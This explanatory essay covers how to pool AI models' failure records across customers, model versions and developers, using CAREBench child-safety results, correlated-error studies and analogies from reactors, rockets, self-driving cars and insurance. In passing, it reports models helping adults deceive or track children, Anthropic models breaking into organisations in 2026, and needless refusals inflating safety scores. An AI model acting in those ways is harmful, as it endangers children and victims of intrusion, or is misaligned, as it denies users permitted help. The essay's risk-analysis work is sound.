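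Differences in tasks alone can make complete pooling wrong. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 short conversations and once in 1,000 long agent runs. Agent runs make up 1 per cent of one customer's use and half of another's. Their overall failure rates are about 2 and 50 per 100,000, even though they use the same model. If both customers have the same exposure, the pooled rate is about 26 per 100,000, which is 13 times the true rate for the first customer and about half the true rate for the second. The analyst should pool the records separately for each kind of task and then weight the results by each customer's operational profile.

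Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, do this for the machine-learning components of safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. They divide the operating conditions into situations. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night make eight situations. Each situation has its own failure probability, which they update with Bayes' theorem. If the system is unsure which situation it was in, an observation counts fractionally towards several. The overall risk is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each situation occurs. On an object detector for road scenes, they found that a single failure rate hid both the situations where the detector performed poorly and those with little data. Dividing the conditions this way leaves less evidence for each situation, since ten yes-or-no conditions would make 1,024 situations.

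If two customers' failure rates on the same kind of task are within a factor of two of each other, with 95 per cent confidence, then *d*² is (ln 2/1.96)², or about 0.125, and one customer's record provides at most as much information about the other's rate as eight failures observed there would. The factor of two is a guess, and the rates could easily differ by more if one customer switches off the filters.

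More customers using the same model add exposure without adding systems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) restates a theoretical result that when many institutions use one model, its errors coincide perfectly across all of them. Self-driving cars showed this effect in December 2023, when two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck a few minutes apart because their software misjudged how the truck would move. An analyst could count this as two crashes or one fault. A million clean runs of one model across 100 customers reveal a lot about that model but very little about how much models differ.

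### Successive models from one developer

A new model usually inherits training data, methods and safety rules from its predecessor, and the two tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2.2 points on another, after adjusting for accuracy.

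Models that make similar mistakes can still have different failure rates, because a developer can set out to reduce one kind of failure between versions. In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts that pose a risk to children. Some prompts come from an adult who wants help to deceive or track a child, and others from a child who is becoming dependent on the AI. A model fails if its response makes the harm more likely instead of refusing or steering the user towards help. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on 58.0 per cent of the prompts and its successor GPT-5.5 on 21.7 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 7.0 per cent and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 2.3 per cent.

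Both developers cut the failure rate about threefold. On the logarithmic scale, the two drops are 0.98 and 1.11. Their mean square is 1.1, and its reciprocal is the ceiling of 0.9 observed failures. Even a million tests of GPT-5.4 would therefore provide less information about GPT-5.5's failure rate than one observed failure of GPT-5.5.

Two pairs of models are far too few to establish that each new version fails a third as often as the last. If that rule held, an analyst could divide the old rate by three and borrow much more from the old data, just as experts rescale the members of a pool with homogenisation factors. The improvement may also be limited to the failures that developers measure and train against. A model that can work alone for longer can fail in ways its predecessor had no opportunity to, and the old record contains no exposure to those failures.

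### Models from different developers

Developers train their models in broadly similar ways, on large overlapping collections of public text followed by further training on human and automated feedback. They also sell the models for similar work. An analyst who knew only this might judge their failure rates exchangeable. The seven rates on CAREBench show how wide the population would then have to be:

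| Model | Developer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 31.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | xAI | 33.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 58.0% |

With 500 prompts for each model, chance explains almost none of these differences.

#### Predicting an eighth model

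If another developer releases a model that nobody has tested on CAREBench, the analyst can predict its failure rate by fitting a population distribution to the seven rates. The beta distribution with the same mean and variance as those rates is beta(1.23, 3.36). A logistic-normal distribution instead treats the log odds of failure as normal, here with a mean of −1.35 and a standard deviation of 1.37.

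| Population fitted to the seven rates | Centre | 90% range for an eighth model |
|---|---|---|
| Beta, parameters treated as known | Mean 27% | 3% to 63% |
| Logistic-normal, parameters treated as known | Median 21% | 3% to 71% |
| Logistic-normal, parameters uncertain | Median 21% | 1.5% to 82% |

The last row allows for having estimated the mean and standard deviation from only seven models. It replaces the normal distribution with Student's *t* with six degrees of freedom, so the range of log odds is

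−1.35 ± 1.94 × 1.37 × √(1 + 1/7)

The upper end of the resulting range is 55 times the lower end. A developer could release almost any model without surprising the analyst.

Leaving out one model at a time gives a modest check. When fitted to the other six models, the method predicts a failure rate between 4.6 and 76 per cent for Fable 5, whose observed rate was 2.3 per cent. This was the only miss among the seven models, which is unsurprising for a 90 per cent interval, but pooling would have overestimated the failure rate of the safest model on the list.

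The pool also loses influence quickly. The two beta parameters add up to 4.6, so the seven models together carry the weight of 4.6 prompts. If the eighth model passes its first 20 prompts, its estimated failure rate is 1.23/24.6, or 5 per cent. After 100 prompts, the population mean has a weight of only 4 per cent. For failures as common as these, testing the new model is better than pooling.

The case for borrowing is stronger when failures are too rare to test for, and the borrowed data should then be measured in failures rather than prompts. The logarithms of the seven rates have a variance of 1.27. If rates of a rare failure varied as much between models, data from seven well-measured models would be equivalent to 1/(1.27 × 8/7), or 0.7, of a failure. This is only slightly more than the half failure in a Jeffreys prior, although the pool also supplies an exposure, and therefore a level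 for the rate. A single model's record from another developer is equivalent to at most 0.4 of a failure, because the mean squared difference in log rates is 2.7 across the 19 pairs of models from different developers.

The seven AI models also come from only five developers. A statistical model with a separate level for developers would suit the data better, but the spread between developers is hard to estimate from only five, three of which have one AI model each. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are further apart than GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.

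#### What the benchmark rates leave out

Gemini, Grok and Kimi have nearly the same total number of failures but fail differently. Most of Gemini's failures were partial refusals that still gave useful help, while Grok and Kimi more often produced a finished script or working code. In each run through the 500 prompts, GPT-5.4 had about 52 responses that the judges scored 4 or more for severity on a scale of 1 to 5, which was 18 per cent of its failures. Kimi had 70 (42 per cent), Grok 127 (77 per cent) and Fable 5 none. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate but fewer severe failures than Kimi and Grok, which failed little more than half as often. An analyst who treated mild failures as precursors of severe ones would need a different probability of escalation for every model, but pooling was meant to supply that link between mild and severe failures.

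Some of the gap between developers may come from how the models were judged. Three of the tested models also acted as judges, and Opus 4.6 had 70 per cent of the weight in the combined score. Kim and colleagues found that model judges tend to overrate weaker models, especially those from their own developer. However, the panel of judges agreed with parents' verdicts about as well as parents agreed with one another. The benchmark also does not penalise needless refusals, and a dummy model that refused everything was rated acceptable 99.9 per cent of the time. A low failure rate may therefore partly reflect a tendency to refuse.

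These are also single responses to single messages in English, and even the worst are far from catastrophic. They show that models from similar origins can have very different failure rates, but not how much the rates would vary for an agent's attack on critical infrastructure. That spread might be narrower because every developer guards against such attacks, or wider because only some models are capable of them.

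### Reactors, rockets and self-driving cars

Other technologies share no parts, tasks or staff with language models, so nothing justifies using a reactor's failure rate for an AI model. Other technologies can still show how much failure rates tend to vary within a family of complex systems and how regulators treat a new system with no operating history.

#### Reactors of mixed design

The American reactors of 1984 came from several manufacturers, and the 95th percentile of the population distribution fitted to their shutdown rates was 26 times the 5th. For a lognormal fitted to the CAREBench rates, the ratio is about 41, so by this measure the AI models differ only a little more than the reactors did. Data from 66 reactors were enough to estimate the spread fairly well, but with only seven models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the standard deviation of the log rates runs from 0.7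 to 2.5. The reactor data can therefore help set the scale of a hyperprior, and a standard deviation of about 1 looks reasonable for both reactors and AI models.

#### New launch vehicles

US rules for rocket launches come closest to a legal precedent for pooling across makers. A launch company must estimate the probability that its vehicle will fail, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can judge the danger to people on the ground. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the estimate must account for earlier flights of vehicles that other companies developed and launched in similar circumstances. After two flights, the estimate is based on the vehicle's own record instead.

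The estimated failure rate depends heavily on what counts as "similar circumstances". Of seven rockets from companies that had never reached orbit, six failed on their first attempt (Falcon 1, Electron, LauncherOne, Alpha, RS1 and Terran 1) and one succeeded (New Glenn, in 2025). Of seven from makers with orbital experience, two failed on their first flight (Ariane 5 and Japan's H3) and five succeeded (Atlas V, Delta IV, Falcon 9, Antares and Vulcan). Pooling all 14 would give a failure rate of 57 per cent, which describes neither group. A complete list would change these figures, but the maker's experience clearly belongs in the model, as reactor age did.

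An analyst could try the same split for AI developers, but AI failures and demands are harder to count. Each rocket launch is one public demand, and anyone can see whether the rocket reached orbit. AI failures can go undetected, and some of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into in 2026 had not noticed the intrusions.

#### Self-driving fleets

Of the three, self-driving cars are the most like AI models, since they run on machine learning and a software update can change a whole fleet overnight. Miles driven are also a natural measure of their exposure. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the 3/*t* rule. Several fleets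 together would reach 275 million miles sooner, but their combined record would show this only if they had the same death rate.

Regulators have not assumed that similar systems from different developers fail alike. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits but let Waymo keep operating. The companies drove in different cities, at different speeds and with different software. California also required every company testing such cars to report its miles and how often a human took over, but the companies used different rules for which takeovers to count.

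### Why ten clean records are not ten independent ones

Shared training data and methods make it more plausible that two models have similar failure rates, which is a reason to pool their failure data. They also make the models more likely to fail on the same inputs, in which case the second model's failure data adds less independent evidence.

A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose *k* models each fail at rate λ per task and all attempt the same *n* tasks. A fraction *q* of each model's failures has a common cause that makes every model fail on the same task, and the remaining failures are independent. The chance that all *k* records are clean is then approximately

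e^(−λ*n*(*q* + *k*(1 − *q*)))

so *k* clean records are worth *q* + *k*(1 − *q*) independent ones. For ten models with 1,000 tasks each:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Independent records | Rate ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Above 1 in 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | Above 1 in 1,800 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | Above 1 in 630 |
| 1 | 1 | Above 1 in 330 |

All four rows assume that the tasks include whatever triggers the common cause. If they don't, clean records provide no evidence about that cause, whether there are ten or a hundred. Outside testing makes it more likely that the tasks miss the trigger for several developers at once, because a few organisations test models from several developers, often with the same tasks. An oversight in one set of tasks then affects every developer's record. Shared tasks can also cause failures. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking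 exercise, a prompt error that encouraged rule-breaking could have produced failures in several models at once.

#### How often models fail together

In the largest measurements, which used multiple-choice tests, Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on about 12,000 questions and 71 models on about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first set and 60 per cent on the second, compared with 13 and 33 per cent expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more often. On the second set, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer to about 74 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. The most capable models, whose rare failures matter most, may therefore be the least independent.

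One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models. An outsider who treats models from different developers as separate evidence may therefore be counting some models twice.

Choosing dissimilar models reduces shared errors, but not to the level expected by chance. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked 38 models to answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each. They measured how similar two models were by how well pairs of their responses compressed together, since texts with common patterns take up less space as one file. On ten separate benchmarks, they compared this similarity with how often two models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is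 chance and 1 is the most agreement possible. The average fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. How close two models' answers were in meaning predicted almost nothing by itself.

CAREBench provides a similar test for safety failures. All seven models failed on three of its 500 prompts. If the models had failed independently at their overall rates, the expected number of such prompts would have been about 0.004. Fable 5, the best model, failed on 11 or 12 prompts in a typical run, so roughly a quarter of its failures were on prompts that every other model also failed.

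#### Whether the models agree too much

Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that claims of excessive agreement between models depend on the baseline for independence and on the set of models and questions. Many models get hard questions wrong, so a baseline that ignores difficulty will exaggerate how alike the models are. The CAREBench figure of 0.004 has this weakness because it treats all 500 prompts as equally hard. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all gave wrong answers to 6 of 46 graduate-level science questions, often with high confidence. The sample is small, and shared training data, a common misconception or flawed questions could each explain the result.

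Jo's objection is a good one to the claim that the industry has become a monoculture, but it matters much less to an analyst with ten clean records. A second clean record adds little to the first on inputs where the models fail together, whether they do so because they learned from the same text or because those inputs are hard for any system. The cause matters again when predicting failures for a developer with new methods, whose models would escape a fault in the shared data but still face the hard inputs.

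#### Forty-eight clean records

An experiment with AI-written software shows that a set of clean records can be badly misleading. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, in three programming languages. The agents produced 69 programs, and the 48 that passed an entry test of 200 random inputs were then tested on a million more.

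Together, those 48 programs passed 9,600 tests without a failure. An analyst who pooled them completely would conclude that their average failure rate was below 312 per million, but the average in the million-input campaign was 387 per million. The analyst's bound was too low because the analyst ignored the entry test, which had removed every program that failed, so the remaining records could not contain a failure. The same selection occurs when a developer releases a model only after retraining it or adding filters until it passes its safety tests.

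Two or more programs also failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent, and these shared failures occurred across companies and languages. Many occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous, so changing developers would not prevent them. Diversity still helped, since a majority vote among three programs cut the average from 387 failures per million to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible trios had no failures. If failures had been independent, the average for a trio would have been below 0.5 per million.

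AI models now write many tests as well as the software being tested. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the risk of having similar models build, defend and test a program. A flaw that they all tend to miss gets into the code and past both the defender and the tests. A clean result then partly reflects how similar the models are.

When several developers have clean records, an analyst can calculate the pooled bound with *q* at zero and at one, and report both results. If the testers publish their tasks, the analyst can also count distinct tasks instead of adding up every model's runs. Neither step covers triggers that all the tests omit. Those need a separate term in the estimate, like the one for accident paths missing from an event tree.

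### Arguments for and against pooling across developers

The best argument for pooling is that the estimate for a model with no serious failures depends on its prior, so an analyst who doesn't use other models' records still has to base that prior on something else.

Quantitative risk modellers also argue that explicit numbers are easier to correct. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the frequency of attacks by their chance of success and the harm they cause. Where data are missing, they use structured expert judgement, as nuclear and aviation analysts have long done. Murray and colleagues point out that the FAA can hold aircraft makers to fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours because the limit is a number. A forecast that AI will multiply damage by ten is also much easier to prove wrong than a forecast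 of a "significant" increase.

Their method includes a form of pooling across developers. It aims to produce rules such as "if a model scores above X on this benchmark, expected annual damage exceeds a billion dollars", which apply to models from any company. The benchmark score is an explanatory variable, and models with equal scores are treated as identical. This can hide large differences in severe failures. Grok's and Gemini's CAREBench totals differ by about one percentage point, yet Grok had at least three times as many severe failures.

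Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack and estimated that current AI raised the expected harm in seven. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet, but argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. This is a good reason to use the numbers in research, but a weaker justification when a figure reaches a regulator or a board without the warning.

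#### Insurers

Insurers have pooled sparse records for over a century. Actuaries call the weight they give a customer's own claims "credibility". Hans Bühlmann's 1967 credibility formula is the same weighted average used to estimate a reactor's failure rate when rates across reactors follow a gamma distribution. Pooling suits insurers because premiums need to be right only on average, so overcharging one customer offsets undercharging another.

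Chance variations in claims cancel across firms only when the claims are independent. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of an AI-related claim in a year. The insurer expects ten claims, and more than 20 would be very unlikely. Now suppose a tenth of each firm's risk comes from a fault in a model that they all use. The expected number is still ten, but every firm makes a claim in about one year in 1,000. An insurer that set its premiums using the correct pooled rate could still go bankrupt in such a year. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI liabilities. An insurer that offers cover can cap its payouts or pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, but the public cannot cap its losses from a catastrophe.

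#### Objections to the data and the models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the main objections from a workshop of 22 experts. Classical risk assessment depends on listing the ways a system can fail, and general-purpose AI can fail in ways nobody has listed. Incident reports are selective, and developers have no common template for making their results comparable. Most current models assume, with little justification, that their parameters are independent, and the number of possible correlations grows from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. A new training method can also change the risk suddenly, which would make the pooled records obsolete.

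Each objection has at least a partial answer. A separate term can allow for unlisted failures, although its size is a matter of judgement. If the analyst knows the disclosure rule, the model can include it, and regular reports of exposure would remove much of the bias. Calculating the result with and without a common cause shows how much the independence assumption matters. Discounting by *d*² allows for change between versions, as long as the next change resembles the earlier ones. Jackson and colleagues want quantification alongside independent evaluation and institutions that keep the risk models up to date. Their co-authors include Malcolm Murray, the lead researcher on both SaferAI papers.

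The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can check a pooled estimate of catastrophic failure. When every developer's record is clean, the data fit a low average rate and a wide spread equally well, and a wrong population fits as well as a right one. Defenders of pooling can reply that the method can be tested on more common failures. An analyst could publish a predicted range for each new model's failure rate before anyone runs the benchmark, then count how often the measured rate falls within it. This would show whether the assumed spread is realistic for those failures. Applying the same spread to catastrophes would still require assuming that the two kinds of failure vary in the same way, which the severity scores on CAREBench give some reason to doubt.
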